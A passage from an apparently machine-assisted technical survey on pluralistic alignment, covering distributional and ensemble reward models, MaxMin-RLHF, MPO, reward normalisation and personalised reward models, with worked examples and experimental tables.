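| Reward model | Training data | Jailbreak rate | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
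| Ordinary | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Normal distribution | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Normal distribution, cautious | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Evenly spaced scores | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Evenly spaced scores, cautious | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Learning a distribution did not reduce jailbreaks by itself, and both versions did slightly worse than the ordinary model when responses were ranked by mean reward. The improvement came from ranking them cautiously. Caution suits this case because one of the two conflicting objectives was avoiding harm. In the Pell Grant example, where a minority needs information that most users would rather not see, the same rule could rank that information even lower. The conflict in the experiment was also between two sets of instructions, so it is indirect evidence about people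 with different values.

The width of a distribution is hard to interpret because multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same number leaves all the predicted choices unchanged, as Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*. Means of 1 and 0 with standard deviations of 1 predict a 76% preference, and so do means of 10 and 0 with standard deviations of 10. The $r^2$ figure does not change either, because the multiplier cancels. To set the scale, they ask two more questions about each response, such as whether it is at least acceptable and whether it is good. If acceptable means a score above 0, good means a score above 2, and 84% and 16% of people say yes, then the mean and standard deviation must both be about 1. In their experiments, however, other reward models or language models acting as judges answered these questions,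 so the scale reflects the machine judges' scores as well as people's.

The model predicts a separate distribution of scores for each response, so it can show that the warm reply and the blunt reply both divide opinion, but not whether the same people like both. A developer who wants to train a policy for each viewpoint needs that information, because each policy needs a reward that ranks every response.

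### Pairwise calibration

Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, define what it would take for a set of such rewards to match a population. An ensemble consists of rewards $r_1,\dots,r_k$ with weights $\alpha_1,\dots,\alpha_k$ that add up to 1. For any two responses, add up the weights of the rewards that prefer the first:

$$\hat p(x,y_1,y_2) = \sum_{j=1}^{k} \alpha_j\,\mathbf{1}\big[r_j(x,y_1) > r_j(x,y_2)\big]$$

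Let $p^*(x,y_1,y_2)$ be the share of people who prefer the first response. The ensemble is ε-pairwise calibrated if

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat p - p^*)^2\big] \le \varepsilon$$

where the average runs over prompts and over pairs of responses drawn from the starting model. At ε = 0 the shares match on essentially every pair. For the nervous presenter, two rewards are enough: one that prefers the warm reply, with weight 0.7, and one that prefers the blunt reply, with weight 0.3. A bootstrap ensemble whose members all prefer the warm reply is off by 0.3 on this pair, however many members it has.

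Copying everyone's reward would give perfect calibration but require as many rewards as people. Halpern and colleagues prove that far fewer are enough if some error is acceptable. They pick $k$ people at random and give their rewards equal weight. If a share $p^*$ of the population prefers one response to another, the share in the sample has variance $p^*(1-p^*)/k$. This is at most $1/(4k)$, so at least one group of $k$ people must have an average squared error no larger than that. An ensemble of 25 rewards can therefore reach ε = 0.01, a typical error of 10 percentage points, whatever the size of the population. The proof shows that such an ensemble exists but not how to find it, since nobody observes people's complete rewards.

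An ensemble can also have a small average error while leaving out a minority. Removing a group that makes up 5% of the population and rescaling everyone else's weights changes no share by more than 5 percentage points. The ensemble is therefore still 0.0025-calibrated, even though no member represents that group. Similarly, a random sample of 25 people has a 28% chance of including no one from the group.

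Halpern and colleagues consider some omissions desirable, because a calibrated ensemble might contain a reward that most people would find extreme. They call a reward an outlier if it disagrees with a random person much more often than the best available reward does, and prove that a developer can remove outliers with a limited loss of calibration. The guarantee weakens as people disagree more. In one of their datasets, MultiPref, the majority response had 63% support on average, so even the best reward disagrees with a random annotator on at least 37% of pairs. An outlier must disagree at least twice as often, or at least 74% of the time. Even a reward that opposed the majority on every pair would disagree only 63% of the time, so the theorem doesn't rule out any reward in a population that divided.

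Halpern and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no algorithm can find a perfectly calibrated ensemble in time polynomial in the size of the problem, even with a single prompt and exact knowledge of every pairwise share. The ensemble itself doesn't need to be large, since 46 rewards are always enough for ten responses. The difficulty is related to recognising which sets of shares a population could produce. For example, no population of people with consistent preferences could have 90% preferring A to B, 90% B to C and 90% C to A, because each person's ranking can agree with at most two of those three preferences. Such contradictions are much harder to detect when there are many responses. An efficient method for building perfect ensembles would also detect them, and could therefore be used to solve a well-known hard problem about removing cycles from networks. The theorem doesn't rule out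 efficient methods that are only approximately right, which developers would use anyway.

### Fitting the ensemble without annotator identities

One way to obtain several rewards is to cluster annotators into groups and fit a reward to each, but that requires knowing who made which judgements. Halpern and colleagues need only the share of people who preferred each response. They build the ensemble one reward at a time:

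1. Train a reward model on the shares.
2. For each pair, subtract the ensemble's current share from the observed one.
3. Train another reward model on these leftover errors, keeping the earlier models fixed.
4. Choose new weights for all the rewards to minimise the squared error, and repeat from the second step.

Suppose the first reward prefers the warm reply. The ensemble's share for warm over blunt is then 1, the observed share is 0.7 and the leftover error is −0.3. Training pushes the second reward's predicted preference for the warm reply as low as possible, so it favours the blunt reply, and the new weights settle at 0.7 and 0.3. With the published formula, this result depends on the order of the replies. If the blunt reply is listed first, the error is +0.3, and the second reward fits it best by mildly preferring the warm reply too. Training makes the second reward favour the blunt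 reply if it presents the majority's choice first, or presents both orders.

The method doesn't require annotators' identities, but it needs multiple judgements of each pair, which developers often don't collect. Halpern and colleagues could use only the 3,217 comparisons in OpenAI's summarisation data that had at least two labels. They tested the method on four datasets.

| Dataset | Comparisons | Judges per comparison | Average support for the majority choice |
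|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 9,413 | 4.0 | 63% |
| PersonalLLM | 263,256 | 10 (reward models) | 76% |
| HelpSteer2 | 21,000 | 3.5 | 74% |
| Reddit summaries | 3,217 | 7.6 | 84% |

On each dataset they trained eight rewards, starting from Llama 3 models with 8 billion parameters. They compared ensembles of these rewards with an ideal single reward that always picks the majority's choice, which is off by 0.3 when people split 70/30 on a pair. Ensembles of two to four rewards had a lower squared error on new prompts across all four datasets, and the gains tapered off at around six.

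This benchmark treats a single reward as a yes-or-no vote, which makes it easy to beat in one respect. A Bradley-Terry reward also predicts a probability, and when people split 70/30 between two replies, it can predict exactly 70%. The experiment therefore doesn't show that an ensemble predicts the split better than one well-fitted reward. An ensemble's advantage is that a developer can train a separate policy on each reward and so preserve the reply the minority prefers. A single policy trained hard on one reward almost never gives that reply.

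The observed shares are also only rough estimates of the true ones. If the true split is 70/30 and four people judge the pair, the squared difference between the observed and true shares averages about 0.05, so even an ensemble that predicted the true split exactly would appear to have that much error on average. Halpern and colleagues prove that this sampling noise adds the same amount to every ensemble's expected error, so ensembles can still be compared fairly.

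They then tested whether the rewards differed by using each one to rank 100 responses to each of 50 prompts. The rankings differed, though least for the summarisation data. In examples they selected by hand, the top-ranked answers differed mostly in length, tone and emphasis. For the question of whether the Bible is based on facts, all five rewards shown ranked a cautious answer highest, and one of these answers was a single short sentence. For the question of which sport is most difficult, the first and fifth rewards ranked the same answer highest. This is modest evidence of diversity, and none of it links a particular reward to a particular group of people.

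### Two populations with the same shares

An ensemble couldn't capture disagreement between people from this data alone, because different populations can produce identical pairwise shares. For example, two populations could rank the earlier two replies to the nervous presenter and a third, which is a plain list of tips. Each row gives the rankings from best to worst.

| | Half the people | The other half | Everyone's second choice |
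|---|---|---|---|
| Population 1 | warm, plain, blunt | blunt, plain, warm | plain |
| Population 2 | plain, warm, blunt | blunt, warm, plain | warm |

In both populations, exactly half the people prefer warm to plain, half prefer warm to blunt and half prefer plain to blunt. So two equally weighted rewards that match the rankings in either population are perfectly calibrated for both.

Which population the developer assumes affects the replies users get. In population 1, nobody likes the plain reply best or least, so it is the natural compromise. In population 2, half the people like the plain reply best and the other half like it least, so the natural compromise is the warm reply. A developer who trained one policy for each of the two rewards would offer warm and blunt replies for population 1, and plain and blunt replies for population 2. If the developer assumes population 1 but the users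 are population 2, half of them are never offered their favourite, the plain reply.

More comparisons of the same kind wouldn't help, since all the shares are already exact. Asking each person to pick the best of the three replies would help, because the warm reply would get half the votes in population 1 and none in population 2. Halpern and colleagues accept that comparisons can't recover the real groups, and aim for any ensemble that matches the shares. They suggest collecting rankings or best-of-several choices to learn more about the groups. This limit is one case of a wider problem with comparison data, which also affects methods that don't use ensembles.

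### Ways of using the ensemble

A calibrated ensemble describes a range of preferences but does not determine what the user should see. Halpern and colleagues suggest several ways to use one, and each requires a further decision.

The system can collect a response from each policy and show them side by side, or combine them into a consensus statement. This suits advice and brainstorming. Someone has to decide how many answers to show, in what order, and whether a view held by 5% of people gets as much space as one held by 70%. A consensus statement needs a rule for what counts as consensus. Larger ensembles also require more computation, because the system must run every policy for every request.

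The system can pick the policy that best fits the user's stated preference. In *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback*, a new user instead answers a few comparison questions, and the system combines its learned rewards to fit the answers. Either way, the developer must decide which policies to make available and choose a default for people who express no preference. Halpern and colleagues keep the ensemble small partly because they worry that extreme personalisation could create echo chambers.

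The system can sample a policy with probabilities equal to the weights. Over many requests this preserves variety, which is useful for creative work. In the presentation example, 70% of replies would be warm, but they would go to users at random. A user would therefore get the reply they prefer 58% of the time on average (0.7² + 0.3²), compared with 70% if everyone got the warm one. In exchange, people who prefer bluntness would get it 30% of the time instead of never. The shares alone don't determine whether that trade-off is fair.

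Sampling reproduces the population's split only if each policy nearly always gives the reply its reward ranks highest. In the earlier example, each of the two groups values its favourite reply 2 points higher, and its own policy gives that reply only 88% of the time. A 70/30 mixture of the two policies would therefore give the warm reply 65% of the time rather than 70%. Halpern and colleagues define calibration by how the rewards rank responses, and they describe this definition as an approximation that fits best when λ is low.

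A developer could also average the rewards into one score and train a single policy. Calibration doesn't determine how to scale the rewards for this, because it depends only on which response each reward ranks higher. If the reward with weight 0.7 gives the warm reply 1 and the blunt reply 0, and the other does the opposite, the warm reply averages 0.7 and the blunt reply 0.3. Multiplying the second reward by ten leaves the ensemble's calibration unchanged, but raises the blunt reply's average to 3, above the warm reply's 0.7. Worst-case scoring has the same problem, since the lowest score depends on each reward's scale.

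The developer can avoid the problem of scale by averaging votes, so that each response's score is the weighted share of reward models that rank it above a randomly drawn alternative. If the ensemble is perfectly calibrated, this score equals the Borda score, so the policy would favour the same responses as one trained on an ordinary single reward under ideal conditions.

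## Can separate rewards for groups be combined into one fair model?

If developers know which annotator made each judgement, they can fit a separate reward to each group of like-minded people and then choose how to combine the groups. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) calls this a natural remedy, but points out that it raises the questions of which aggregation rule to use and what welfare that rule guarantees. Ordinary RLHF sidesteps these questions by pooling everyone's labels. The rule in MaxMin-RLHF, which Chakraborty and colleagues proposed alongside their impossibility theorem, is to train the model for whichever group is worst off.

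### How MaxMin-RLHF works

The method first sorts annotators into groups by their choices. Developers decide how many groups there will be, start with that many different reward models, and repeat two steps:

1. Assign each annotator to the reward model that best predicts their choices. For annotator $h$, with comparisons $D_h$, this is the model $r_u$ with the largest value of

$$\prod_{(x,y^+,y^-)\in D_h} \sigma\big(r_u(x,y^+) - r_u(x,y^-)\big)$$

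2. Refit each reward model on the comparisons of the annotators now assigned to it.

Suppose an annotator made three choices. The first reward model gave those choices probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and the second gave them 0.3, 0.4 and 0.6. The products are 0.50 and 0.07, so the annotator joins the first group. The procedure stops when the assignments no longer change. It is a form of expectation-maximisation, a standard technique for fitting mixtures, and like other such techniques it can settle on a poor grouping if it has a bad starting point. It also needs several judgements from each annotator, because one choice is weak evidence of which group someone belongs to.

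The second stage trains one policy on all the group rewards:

$$\max_\pi \Big\{ \min_u \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[r_u(x,y)\big] \;-\; \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) \Big\}$$

At each training step, developers estimate each group's average reward under the current policy and update the policy using the reward of the group with the lowest average. If group A averages 1.2 and group B averages 0.7, the next update is meant to raise B's reward. Once B overtakes A, the updates switch to A. Group size doesn't affect which group is chosen, so a group making up 1% of the population gets the same priority as one making up 99%.

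The minimum is taken over each group's average reward across all prompts, so a group that gets excellent cooking advice and poor medical advice may not count as the worst off. But there is a reason to average first. *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that fairness depends on the returns each party can expect, rather than on each outcome separately. A policy that alternates between two replies can be fair to two groups even if each reply disappoints one of them.

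### What the experiments found

Chakraborty and colleagues tested the method on Tulu2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter language model. GPT-4 again simulated the annotators. Each of three datasets had two groups of 40 simulated users, 30 for training and 10 for testing, and the two groups had opposite instructions. By the fourth round of clustering, every user was in the right group. This was an easy test, because the method started with the correct number of groups and everyone in a group followed the same instruction.

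As before, GPT-4 judged the trained policies against the original Tulu2-7B on 50 prompts, using each group's standards. The table gives the win rate averaged over the two groups.

| Opposed preferences | MaxMin-RLHF | Single reward, 1:1 data | Single reward, 10:1 data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary / expert | 58.75% | 53.99% | 50.10% |
| Concise / informative | 55.25% | 53.87% | 49.97% |
| Friendly / unfriendly | 56.67% | 54.24% | 50.50% |

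The fairer comparison for MaxMin is with a single reward trained on balanced data rather than 10:1 data, because the researchers describe clustering equal numbers of users from the two groups and report only one MaxMin result per dataset. On the friendly/unfriendly dataset, the gain over balanced data is 2.43 percentage points, or one or two prompts out of 50 for each group. A win rate measured on 50 prompts has a standard error of about 7 points, so none of the three gains over balanced data is convincing alone, although all three are positive. The gain over 10:1 data is larger, and most of it comes from the minority. On the same dataset, the single-reward model trained on 10:1 data won 56% of comparisons by the majority's standards and 45% by the minority's. A developer who can identify the groups might get much of the benefit by collecting equal amounts of data from each.

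In the friendly/unfriendly experiment, MaxMin-RLHF won 57.78% of comparisons when GPT-4 preferred friendly answers and 55.56% when it preferred unfriendly ones. If GPT-4 had judged only friendliness, the two figures should add up to about 100%, but they add up to 113%. Some of the improvement probably came from qualities that both groups liked, or from noise.

Small groups are harder to help, because each group's reward is estimated from that group's own data. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) repeated the earlier film-review experiment with minorities of different sizes. Under MaxMin-RLHF, the minority did roughly as well as the majority only when its share reached about 20%. The paper attributes this to error in the estimated reward. The bound on that error shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons from the group, so a group that supplies 1% of the data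 has a bound about ten times larger than the full dataset's. The policy is then trained to maximise a badly estimated reward.

To remedy this, they learn a set of shared traits from everyone's data and only a few weights for each group, much like the compact personalised reward described earlier. In a second film-review task, the majority wanted concise reviews and the minority wanted reviews that were both concise and positive. With a 1% minority, sharing traits raised the minority's average score from 0.590 under MaxMin-RLHF to 0.687. A policy trained on the true rewards scored 0.808. On mathematics problems, sharing raised the score of a 5% minority from 0.137 to 0.288. But at 15% and 20%, ordinary MaxMin-RLHF did better, perhaps because the shared traits limited what each group's reward could express. Mukherjee and colleagues also state an error bound that depends only on the total amount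 of data. This can't be right for very small groups, because the data wouldn't determine the weights of a group that supplied no comparisons.

### Other ways to combine the groups

A simpler option, known as multi-objective RLHF, is to give each group a weight $w_u$, add up the weighted rewards and train on the total. Developers have to choose the weights in advance, and each new set requires another reinforcement-learning run. *MPO* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2025) shows that max-min training is a version of this method in which the rewards determine the weights. It uses the weights that make the best achievable total as low as possible.

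Developers can also train a separate model for each group and average the models' parameters, the numbers inside each network. Ramé and colleagues proposed this in 2023 under the name "rewarded soups", and Jang and colleagues proposed "personalised soups" the same year. Averaging takes very little computation once the models are trained, and the merged model is no larger than any of the originals. But a network's output is not a linear function of its parameters, so an equal merge of two models may not behave like a model trained on the average of their rewards. Wang and colleagues criticise such methods for lacking a theoretical justification.

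Their own method, Mixing Preference Optimization (MPO), combines the finished policies' probabilities instead:

$$\pi(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \prod_u \pi_u(y\mid x)^{w_u}, \qquad \sum_u w_u = 1$$

This works because, under a KL penalty, the best policy $\pi_u$ for reward $r_u$ is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r_u/\lambda}$. Raising each policy to the power $w_u$ and multiplying the results therefore gives a policy proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{\sum_u w_u r_u/\lambda}$, which is the policy that training on the weighted sum would produce. Developers can set the weights or use a short optimisation to find the max-min weights, without further reinforcement learning. The formula applies to whole responses, which are too numerous to list, so a system that mixes the policies' probabilities word by word only approximates it.

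Multiplying the policies is different from picking one of them at random. In the earlier example, each of two groups values its favourite reply 2 points above the other reply. If the group that prefers warmth has a weight of 0.7 and the other group has 0.3, then at λ = 0.1, picking a policy at random with those probabilities gives the warm reply 70% of the time, while multiplying the policies gives it 99.97% of the time. This is because the product is the policy for a single averaged reward, so it has the same preference collapse.

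| Method | Training | Models needed to answer a user | Changing the balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | One reward per group, then one policy | One | Train the policy again |
| Weighted sum | One reward per group, then one policy | One | Train the policy again |
| Merged parameters | One policy per group | One | Average the parameters again |
| MPO | One policy per group | All of them | Change the weights |

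Wang and colleagues compared three of these methods on three objectives: helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. They used Qwen 2.5-7B, another 7-billion-parameter model. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 judged each method's answers against the starting model's. "Lowest" is each method's win rate on its worst objective.

| Method | Lowest, λ = 0.1 | Average, λ = 0.1 | Lowest, λ = 0.5 | Average, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
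| Rewarded soups | 44.8% | 53.5% | 50.0% | 51.9% |
| MaxMin-RLHF | 44.6% | 50.7% | 46.1% | 51.6% |
| MPO | 46.3% | 51.2% | 53.1% | 55.0% |

MPO had the highest minimum score in both settings, but at λ = 0.1 every method produced a model less helpful than the starting one. MaxMin-RLHF had the lowest minimum both times, although it is designed to raise it. The max-min rule may not be the cause, since MaxMin-RLHF used ready-made reward models while MPO used policies trained directly on the comparisons. The objectives were also qualities of an answer, such as humour, rather than groups of people. At λ = 0.1, MPO gave the humour policy almost no weight because the harmlessness policy already scored well enough on humour. A group's weight under max-min therefore does not measure how well the model serves that group.

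### Who is worst off?

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) credits MaxMin-RLHF and similar methods with making the aggregation rule more explicit. An explicit rule is easier to criticise, and max-min depends on knowing which group is worst off, which comparisons do not reveal. Suppose two groups give replies $x$ and $y$ these rewards:

| | Reply x | Reply y |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 1 | 4 |
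| Group B | 3 | 2 |
| Lower of the two | 1 | **2** |
| Group A, with 5 added | 6 | 9 |
| Lower of the two, after the change | **3** | 2 |

Adding 5 to both of A's scores switches the max-min choice from $y$ to $x$. The difference between A's scores is still 3, so A's members would make the same choices as before, and a developer couldn't tell from any amount of comparison data which version is correct. The average score is 1 point higher for $y$ in both versions, so averaging avoids this problem.

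This is an instance of the theorem by Shirali and colleagues mentioned earlier, which allows only weighted sums. To see why, write a response's rewards from all the groups as a vector $\mathbf{r}$, and let $f$ be the rule that turns them into one score. Adding a constant to each group's scores, written as a vector $\mathbf{c}$, changes no comparison, so it shouldn't change the trained policy. With a KL penalty, the policy depends on the differences between scores, so for all $\mathbf{r}_1$, $\mathbf{r}_2$ and $\mathbf{c}$,

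$$f(\mathbf{r}_2+\mathbf{c}) - f(\mathbf{r}_1+\mathbf{c}) = f(\mathbf{r}_2) - f(\mathbf{r}_1)$$

Setting $\mathbf{r}_1$ to zero shows that $g(\mathbf{r}) = f(\mathbf{r}) - f(\mathbf{0})$ satisfies $g(\mathbf{r}+\mathbf{c}) = g(\mathbf{r}) + g(\mathbf{c})$. If $f$ is continuous, only a linear $g$ can do this, so $f$ must be affine, meaning a weighted sum plus a constant:

$$f(\mathbf{r}) = a + \sum_u w_u r_u$$

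Shirali and colleagues state their condition as preserving the ranking of responses, which is slightly too weak. For example, cubing the average reward preserves the ranking but changes the gaps between scores, and therefore the policy.

The result rules out max-min and Nash welfare, which multiplies people's utilities. It doesn't determine the weights, so even a rule that gives one group all the weight passes the test. Shirali and colleagues consider equal weight for each person the natural choice. They also assume that everyone chooses with the same sharpness β. Without that assumption, the size of a group's reward differences would be uncertain, and so would the average.

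A result in *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee et al.) has the same problem. The paper states that the worst-off group is always the one whose own ideal policy spreads its probability most evenly over responses. But adding 5 to all of a group's scores can change which group is worst off without changing that group's ideal policy, so the claim can be true only under some convention for where each group's scale starts.

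A 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, cited in *The Sign Estimator* (2025), also supports adding utilities. The theorem assumes that each person, and society as a whole, ranks gambles consistently, that society treats people symmetrically, and that society is indifferent between two gambles whenever every individual is. Under those conditions, society must rank gambles by the sum of people's utilities.

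Many people find the consequences of maximising a sum hard to accept, such as giving one group 5 and another 0 rather than giving both 2. *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* argues that sums are efficient and impartial but generally not equitable. It uses a generalised Gini welfare function, which ranks the parties from worst off to best off and gives more weight to the worse off. Putting all the weight on the lowest gives max-min, and equal weights give the average. Any weights in between still require identifying who is worse off. With weights of 0.8 for the worse-off group and 0.2 for the other, adding 5 to group A's scores again switches the choice from $y$ to $x$.

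*Invariant Price of Anarchy and Multiplicative Smoothness* (2026) gives the general principle that which welfare functions are admissible depends on how far one person's utility can be compared with another's. A developer who wants to help the worst-off group needs some evidence of how well off each group is, in addition to preference comparisons.

### Does normalising the rewards help?

The usual response is to put every group's rewards on a common scale before taking the minimum. Adding 5 to A's scores then makes no difference, because normalisation removes the shift. Wang and colleagues report that some researchers subtract each group's lowest score, while others standardise scores to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A developer could just as well subtract each group's highest score. The last column shows how often the max-min policy gives reply $y$ under each method, ignoring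 the KL penalty.

| Normalisation | Group A (x, y) | Group B (x, y) | Share of y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest score becomes 0 | 0, 3 | 1, 0 | 25% |
| Mean 0, standard deviation 1 | −1, 1 | 1, −1 | 50% |
| Highest score becomes 0 | −3, 0 | 0, −1 | 75% |

Each method restores a definite answer, but the answers differ because the methods measure disadvantage differently. Subtracting the lowest score measures how far a group is above its worst outcome. Group A gains a lot from even an occasional $y$, so the policy mostly serves B. Subtracting the highest score measures how far a group falls short of its best outcome. A has more to lose, so the policy gives A its preferred response more often. Standardising treats the two groups' stakes as equal, even though A's stake is three times as large according to the rewards. The developer has to make a value judgement to choose between these methods,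 because the comparisons don't determine which is right.

MPO uses a fourth method:

$$\tilde r_u(x,y) = r_u(x,y) - \lambda \ln \mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{r_u(x,y')/\lambda}\big]$$

The subtracted term is the highest reward, after the KL penalty, that group $u$ could get from a model trained only for that group. Maximising the minimum of these normalised rewards therefore minimises the largest alignment gap, which is the loss a group suffers from sharing a model. At λ = 1, with a starting model equally likely to give either reply, the policy gives $y$ 68% of the time. Minimising the largest gap is a reasonable standard of fairness, but it favours groups with strong preferences because they lose more from any compromise.

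### Who defines the groups?

The max-min policy also depends on how developers divide the population, even when people's preferences stay the same. In the earlier example of one reply that has to serve everyone, 70% of people get a utility of 1 from the warm reply only, and the other 30% get 5 from the blunt reply only. Suppose developers know these utilities and can compare them, which is a generous assumption. If they group people by preference, the max-min policy gives the warm reply 83% of the time, and each group averages 0.83. If they group people by age, and every age group has the same 70/30 split, each group averages 0.7 from the warm reply and 1.5 from the blunt one, so the max-min policy always gives the blunt reply.

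Halpern and colleagues say that developers typically cluster annotators either by demographics or by inferred patterns of preference. Demographic groups are easier to explain and can include people whom developers have a particular duty to protect, but their members may disagree with one another. Inferred groups are more uniform, but they may not match any community their members would recognise. A cluster could consist of careless annotators, or of people who want abusive replies, and max-min would treat it like any other group.

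Designers must also choose how many groups to use. Smaller groups can reveal a badly served minority that a coarse division hides. But they also leave fewer comparisons per group, so the group with the lowest estimated reward is more likely to look worst off only because of estimation error. If a weighted sum gives every group equal weight, splitting one group in two doubles its members' influence. Weighting groups by size avoids this, but removes any special protection for small groups.

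A group reward is still fitted to pooled labels, so when members of a group disagree, the minority among them can lose out just as it would in the whole population. The Tulu2-7B experiments couldn't detect this because all the simulated members of a group had the same instruction.

People also belong to several groups at once. MaxMin-RLHF assigns each annotator to exactly one cluster, so someone who wants simple explanations of tax and technical explanations of chemistry must be placed in one or the other. If demographic groups are allowed to overlap, max-min can choose a policy that gives half the population nothing. Suppose a population is split equally between young women, old women, young men and old men. One policy gives young women and old men a utility of 1 and everyone else 0, while another gives everyone 0.4. Women, men, the young and the old each average 0.5 under the first policy,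 so max-min over those four groups prefers it. Protecting every combination of characteristics would prevent this, but the number of groups would grow quickly, leaving less data for each.

### The result is still one policy

All these methods produce one policy, whichever groups and rule developers choose, so everyone who sends the same prompt gets the same distribution of responses. Sometimes that is enough, as when GPT-2 learned to write film reviews that were both positive and short. But when two groups want opposite replies, a policy that balances them equally gives each group its preferred reply only half the time, compared with 88% for separate policies in the earlier example.

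Shirali and colleagues give two reasons for accepting the compromise. The system may be unable to tell which type of user it is serving, or a broadly accepted standard of truth or safety may matter more than individual preferences. Neither reason applies to the nervous presenter if the system knows which style they prefer.

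## How do personalised reward models work, and what do they assume?

A system that knows who is asking can give a blunt reply to people who prefer bluntness and a warm reply to everyone else. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, describe this as changing the rules of a game so that the system chooses after it learns who the user is. Let $p_u$ be the probability that user $u$ prefers the warm reply. Giving everyone the same reply satisfies a user's preference with probability at most $\max(\mathbb{E}[p_u],\,1-\mathbb{E}[p_u])$. Choosing the best reply for each user does so with probability $\mathbb{E}[\max(p_u,\,1-p_u)]$, which is never lower. If 70% of people always prefer warmth and 30% always prefer bluntness, choosing separately raises the probability from 70% to 100%. But knowing the user doesn't help if each person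 prefers the warm reply 70% of the time, because both probabilities are then 70%.

No single user supplies enough data to train a reward model for them alone. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, say this usually takes thousands of comparisons, and add that training and maintaining a language model for each user would be expensive. Real users supply far fewer comparisons. Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025), in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, selected 131 users who had each made at least five comparisons on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous chatbots, and the median was still only seven. In Shenfeld and colleagues' experiments, separate models needed about 25 times as many answers per user as a method that shared structure between users.

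Practical methods therefore learn most of the model from all users' data and make only a small part specific to each user. That part can be a code produced by a neural network, a short list of weights or a written profile.

### Variational preference learning

Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, add a second network, the encoder, which reads a few comparisons the user has already made. It compresses them into a latent vector $z$, a list of numbers whose meaning nobody specifies in advance. The reward model takes $z$ as an extra input. For language models, the method works as follows:

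1. A pretrained language model turns each prompt and response into a numerical embedding.
2. The encoder processes each pair of chosen and rejected responses, then merges the pairs into a summary of the user.
3. From this summary it produces a normal distribution over $z$, and the system draws a value from it.
4. A small network combines $z$ with the embedding of a new response and outputs that user's reward.

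The encoder produces a distribution because a few choices are compatible with several kinds of user. Ideally, training would maximise the probability of each user's choices averaged over every possible $z$, but that average is too hard to compute. Poddar and colleagues maximise a lower bound instead. If $C_u$ is the set of comparisons the encoder reads and $D_u$ is the set the model must predict, the objective is

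$$\max_{\phi,\psi}\; \mathbb{E}_u\Big[\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q_\psi(z\mid C_u)}\sum_{D_u}\log\sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y^+,z)-r_\phi(x,y^-,z)\big)\;-\;\mathrm{KL}\big(q_\psi(z\mid C_u)\,\|\,p(z)\big)\Big]$$

The first term is the ordinary Bradley-Terry objective with $z$ added, so the encoder does well only if its code helps predict the user's other choices. The second term, which is separate from the KL penalty in policy training, keeps the codes close to a fixed distribution $p(z)$. Without it, the encoder could give each training user an arbitrary code, and a new user's code might be unlike any the reward model was trained on.

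The only extra data that training needs, compared with ordinary RLHF, is a record of which comparisons came from the same person. But Poddar and colleagues found that the learned rewards had very different scales for different values of $z$, which interferes with training one policy for all of them. They got better results by replacing the reward with the probability that the user would prefer the response to a randomly drawn alternative. This is the Borda score again, but for a single person, so it preserves that person's ranking.

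Once trained, the encoder processes people's choices in a fixed way. Bose and colleagues and Shenfeld and colleagues, who developed competing methods, both report that its predictions improve little as a new user answers more questions. In their own language experiments, Poddar and colleagues simulated only two or four types of user.

### Rewards as weighted sums

Three groups proposed essentially the same simpler design at about the same time: Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025) in *LoRe*, Shenfeld and colleagues, and Barreto and colleagues. It is the compact form from the first section, in which each response gets a few basis scores shared by all users, and user $u$'s reward is the sum of those scores, weighted by that user's own weights $w_u$.

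The idea comes from recommender systems. Users' rewards can be arranged in a table with a row for each user and a column for each possible response. Almost all the rewards are unknown, but if every row is a mixture of the same few patterns, a handful of known rewards in a row is enough to estimate the rest.

Developers first learn the basis scores and the training users' weights together. For a new user, they freeze the basis and fit only the weights. This is logistic regression, which has no misleading local optima. Barreto and colleagues found that about 30 comparisons were enough for their simulated users. The first stage is harder because the basis scores and weights are both unknown and are multiplied together, so training can settle on a poor solution. Shenfeld and colleagues reduce this risk by starting from a matrix factorisation of the table of users' choices, but this requires many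 people to judge the same pairs.

The methods also differ in which weights they allow. In LoRe the weights can't be negative and must add up to 1, so with one basis score every user has the same reward. To represent people with opposite tastes, LoRe needs a second basis score that is the reverse of the first. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* reports a test with simulated users in which a method with unrestricted weights and one basis score did as well as LoRe with two.

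The system still has to produce a reply that scores well. Barreto and colleagues generated up to 40 candidates and picked the one with the highest personal reward. Developers can also train one policy for each basis score and multiply the policies together, as MPO does, but with one person's weights instead of a whole population's.

### Working out a user's weights

Suppose there are two basis scores, for detail and warmth, with weights $w_1$ and $w_2$. A user prefers a reply scored (0, 1) to one scored (2, 0). The first reply is worth $w_2$ to this user and the second $2w_1$, so the weight on warmth must be more than twice the weight on detail. If the weights are non-negative and add up to 1, as in LoRe, $w_2$ must be above 0.67. Three more choices narrow the range:

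| Chosen reply | Rejected reply | Implication | Possible values of $w_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | (2, 0) | $w_2 > 2w_1$ | 0.67 to 1 |
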